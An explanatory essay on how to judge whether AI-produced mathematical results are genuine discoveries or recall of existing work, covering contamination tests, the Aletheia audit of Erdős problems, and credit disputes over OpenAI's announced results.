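Even the date limit may not keep out all later text. AI Beat (2026) reports that talkie can give some information about Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War despite its cutoff, probably because some later text got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for these leaks by testing models on 2,344 dated historical events. It warns that a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training text, so failing the test doesn't prove that the text was clean.

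Models trained only on old text are also far too weak to attempt the constructions that search agents work on. A useful comparison needs a capable model from shortly before the solution came out, and that model may no longer be available. Zhang and colleagues had to leave two models out of their LiveCodeBench experiment because the developers had withdrawn them.

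## When does a result count as a discovery despite possible recall?

A result can count as a discovery even if the model recalled most of its parts, as long as the system supplied a decisive part that is new. Announcements of AI discoveries usually combine three claims, that the result is correct, that it is new to the literature, and that the system worked it out. Each claim needs its own evidence, and even a perfect verifier can establish only that the result is correct.

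### Correct, new and worked out

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician asked. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reported nine resolved statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements cover only seven problems, four of which they count as unambiguously resolved.

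Judging whether a result is new depends on a literature search, which can turn up an old solution but can't prove that none exists. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet.

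More careful announcements treat novelty as provisional. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing". A user called KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved, but found none for this one.

Training cutoffs, closed-book runs, variants and transcripts all provide evidence about whether a system recalled a result. Even if it did not, a person may have supplied the idea, so whether the system worked the result out is a separate question. Some people mistakenly thought that one of the AI outputs on problem 728 relied on a human's observation, and Tao helped to settle the matter by supporting the view that the AI had produced the proof autonomously.

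A system can also work out a result that isn't new. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished but not released a paper on matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Cheng gave the project to an AI system called Danus. By the experimenters' account, Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to the paper. Its training data may have included the methods, but could hardly have included the unreleased proof.

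### The Aletheia audit

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in early December 2025. Although the agent could search the web, the audit of its answers is one of the most careful attempts to separate the three claims.

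Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions, of which mathematicians could mark 200 as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these interpreted the question in a way Erdős evidently did not intend, which left 13 meaningful solutions.

Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia identified the published solution in five of these cases. In the other four, it gave its own solution, and the human auditors or other readers later found an earlier one. The four solutions outside this group of nine appear to be new, although two settle only one part of a problem. The case study's abstract gives five new solutions and eight old ones, but the table in the later paper lists four new and nine old.

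The four rediscoveries are the most informative about recall.

| Problem | Earlier source | Evidence about where Aletheia's solution came from |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | The logs show no direct copying |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | The agent did not open the post |
| 935 | A comment on a related problem, posted on 20 November 2025 | The agent did not open the page, and the comment is later than the model's training cutoff |
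| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | The agent did not open the paper but mentioned its sequel many times |

Problem 935 is the best case for independent work. It concerns products of consecutive whole numbers and how much of each product comes from primes that divide it more than once. Aletheia used the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1, whose solutions give neighbouring numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, in which every prime factor is repeated. It then showed that the next number can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction in a comment about two weeks before the experiment, too recently for Aletheia to have learned it from him. But Feng and colleagues say the argument is well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so Aletheia probably recalled the ingredients and put them together itself.

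Problem 1089, posed by Erdős, asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. A remark in a 1981 paper answered the question, though its authors seem not to have realised this. Aletheia repeatedly mentioned a 1983 sequel with a very similar title and authors. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. They could check the logs for pages the agent had opened, but not for what the model had absorbed in training.

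To solve Problem 397, the model may have needed to remember only a one-line formula. C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*, and the problem is to determine whether only finitely many products of such numbers coincide. Infinitely many do, because the product for *m* = *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2 always equals the product for *m* = *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1. A forum had discussed the test question since 2012. The proof needs only routine algebra, so the correct answer and neat proof don't show whether the model recalled the formula.

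The team also gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model as Aletheia, and allowed it about twice as much compute per problem. Deep Think solved all four rediscovered problems and three of the four apparently new ones, but only one of the five for which Aletheia had identified a published solution. If Deep Think had no web access, as in the team's scaling experiments, it must have either recalled the rediscovered solutions or worked them out.

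Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound because somebody may still find earlier solutions. They say human results rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They explain the difference by saying that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the solutions were so simple that they would have attracted little attention if a person had written them. Their experts think none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

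### Four weaknesses in the evidence

Aletheia's results are easier to interpret than most because the team reported all 700 attempts. In his 2026 lecture, Tao complained that most evidence about AI mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four weaknesses:

- Reporting bias: developers announce successes but not failures.
- Costs: they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing used.
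- Human scaffolding: it is unclear how much people guided the system.
- Contamination: it is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Reporting bias makes contamination more serious, because a system is more likely to succeed on problems whose solutions already exist. Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems had solutions in the literature, but if 35 did, Aletheia would have succeeded on nine of those 35 (26%) and on four of the other 665 (0.6%). Problems with existing solutions would then make up 5% of the attempts but 69% of the successes. Someone who saw only the successes would therefore need to check each one against the literature.

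Judging whether a result is new takes experts, and there are too few for the current volume of results. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release alone. It also describes trust in mathematics as shifting from referees to Lean. Lean can take over checking correctness, but referees also judge whether a result is new and credits the right people. Tao notes that AI-written mathematics often fails to explain how a result relates to earlier work, which makes these judgements harder.

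### Does beating a record rule out recall?

If an agent beats the best known value and the verifier is right, the agent did not simply copy the published record, but recall may still have played a part.

But experts may have overlooked a paper, as AlphaEvolve's team did with Bukh and Chao's construction. The agent may also have recalled a known object and changed it slightly. This could be true of many search-agent records, since AlphaEvolve's improvements were small, according to Quanta Magazine. One test is to start an ordinary optimiser from the published object. If the optimiser also beats the record, recall and ordinary optimisation would have been enough to produce the agent's result. Finally, the verifier may be wrong, or so tolerant that it accepts circles that overlap slightly.

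The argument is much stronger for an object that either works or doesn't. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A famous conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes size 668 in its timeline of AI results. That size had been the smallest unsolved case since mathematicians constructed a matrix of size 428 in 2005.

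A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a Hadamard matrix of size 668 exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a numerical tolerance. No matrix of this size had been published for an optimiser to refine, and specialists would probably have noticed an earlier solution because this was the smallest open case. The agent could still have used a known template for building such matrices, but finding entries that make the template work at this size would be new.

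The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is similar. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Weinreich notes that the counterexample is easy to check by hand, but that it is much harder to see where it came from. The check shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, but not which ideas the model recalled or how much Alpöge contributed.

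### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to, or advances on, ten open problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI described these as problems with "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

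Mathematicians soon objected, mainly about novelty and credit. One result improves the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). He accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research and called the pattern "completely systematic". In a statement, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026), he wrote that he had tried to raise the problem with OpenAI.

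The other main objection concerned group theory. A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if finite structures can approximate it well in a particular sense, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra's proof shows that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but then found the key step combined ideas from two papers, a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom.

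The Rényi Institute in Budapest, where Kun works, explains which parts were old. Kun had shown that, after negligible changes, finite approximations to a certain kind of group break up into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. Kun and Thom had shown that an approximation consisting of a single expander imposes strong restrictions on related groups. Astra's argument adds a way to match Kun's separate expanders and extract a single one, so that the later theorem applies. A carefully chosen group then violates the restrictions, giving the contradiction. The institute describes the matching method as new, even though it has an interest in stressing Kun's contribution.

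According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post otherwise scathing about OpenAI, the company's paper cites all three earlier papers, although it cites Miller's only once, for a preliminary step. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution, but put much of the blame on the company's publicity. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It changed the "no progress" wording and promised small updates to the paper.

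The Lean proofs could not settle this dispute, because the critics were not questioning whether the results were correct. The dispute also does not show that Astra recalled a solution. Kun and Thom had their theorem in 2019 but did not publish this consequence of it, so there was apparently no complete proof to copy. Kun, Thom and Fournier-Facio have since built on the result, according to MathWorld. The old papers are evidence that the new step was smaller than the announcement suggested.

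The existence of non-sofic groups may have been within reach of other models. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 proved it after the announcement. But by then the answer was known and the proof was online. Knowing that a solution exists can greatly help a search, as AlphaEvolve's experiment with Nikodym sets showed.

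The announcement also illustrates Tao's other complaints. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

### Is recombining old ideas a discovery?

Those who would count such a result as a discovery can point out that human mathematicians also build on what they have read. Thom, whose theorem the non-sofic proof uses, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Feng and colleagues suggest that many open questions may need only a combination of existing techniques that no expert had the time or breadth of knowledge to try. On this view, it would be unreasonable to require a model to solve a problem without using anything it had learned.

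The opposing view is that unacknowledged reuse exaggerates what the model worked out and deprives earlier authors of credit. Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, found very similar ideas in the literature that the disproof did not credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew the earlier results. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, fears that models will paraphrase arguments and obscure their sources until ideas lose their connection to the texts they came from.

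The non-sofic result is a discovery because the matching step and the conclusion were new. But a reader who doesn't know about Kun's and Thom's papers will also credit Astra with the ideas in them. Missing citations therefore offend the people left out and make it impossible to judge how much the model contributed.

The comparison with human mathematicians is also imperfect, because a person can usually say which papers inspired a proof, while a model's citations are a poor guide to what it used. Aletheia's underlying model sometimes invented papers when it had no web access. With web access, the agent made subtler errors, such as citing a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain.

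People therefore have to reconstruct the sources. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI in mathematics from June 2026, asks authors to actively try to find and credit them, and to say so when they can't. Tao goes further, suggesting that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk on it. In its announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signatories, but its remarks on attribution were about whether a person or an AI system had produced a proof, not about earlier mathematicians.

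This standard would slow announcements, but it seems reasonable. It only requires people to identify what was already known and limit their claim of discovery to the rest. They don't have to prove that the model recalled nothing, which is usually impossible.

### What famous conjectures add

A famous problem is much less likely to have an overlooked solution, because many specialists have searched for one. Bloom regards many of the Erdős problems solved by AI as obscure, but he calls the solutions to three well-known ones, numbers 90, 146 and 183, a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research. Number 90 is the unit distance conjecture, and the other two were among OpenAI's ten results.

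In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version of it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is the original form of the finite-field problem that AlphaEvolve worked on. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Anyone who published a proof of local smoothing would also have settled the Kakeya conjecture, so it is very hard to believe that the training data contained a complete proof that nobody had noticed.

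The models could draw on 35 years of partial results, but these had not been enough for the specialists who produced them, so the models must have added something substantial. These successes also make it more plausible that models worked out some of their less famous results rather than recalled them. They don't establish this for any particular result, since a model that can prove a major conjecture can still recall a textbook formula when a problem needs only that.

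A problem's fame does less to rule out recall of ideas that outsiders have not yet published. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. OpenAI disputes one participant's account, and TNW reported that no independent account had emerged. A search of the literature would not reveal whether a researcher's unpublished idea had reached a model or the people directing it.
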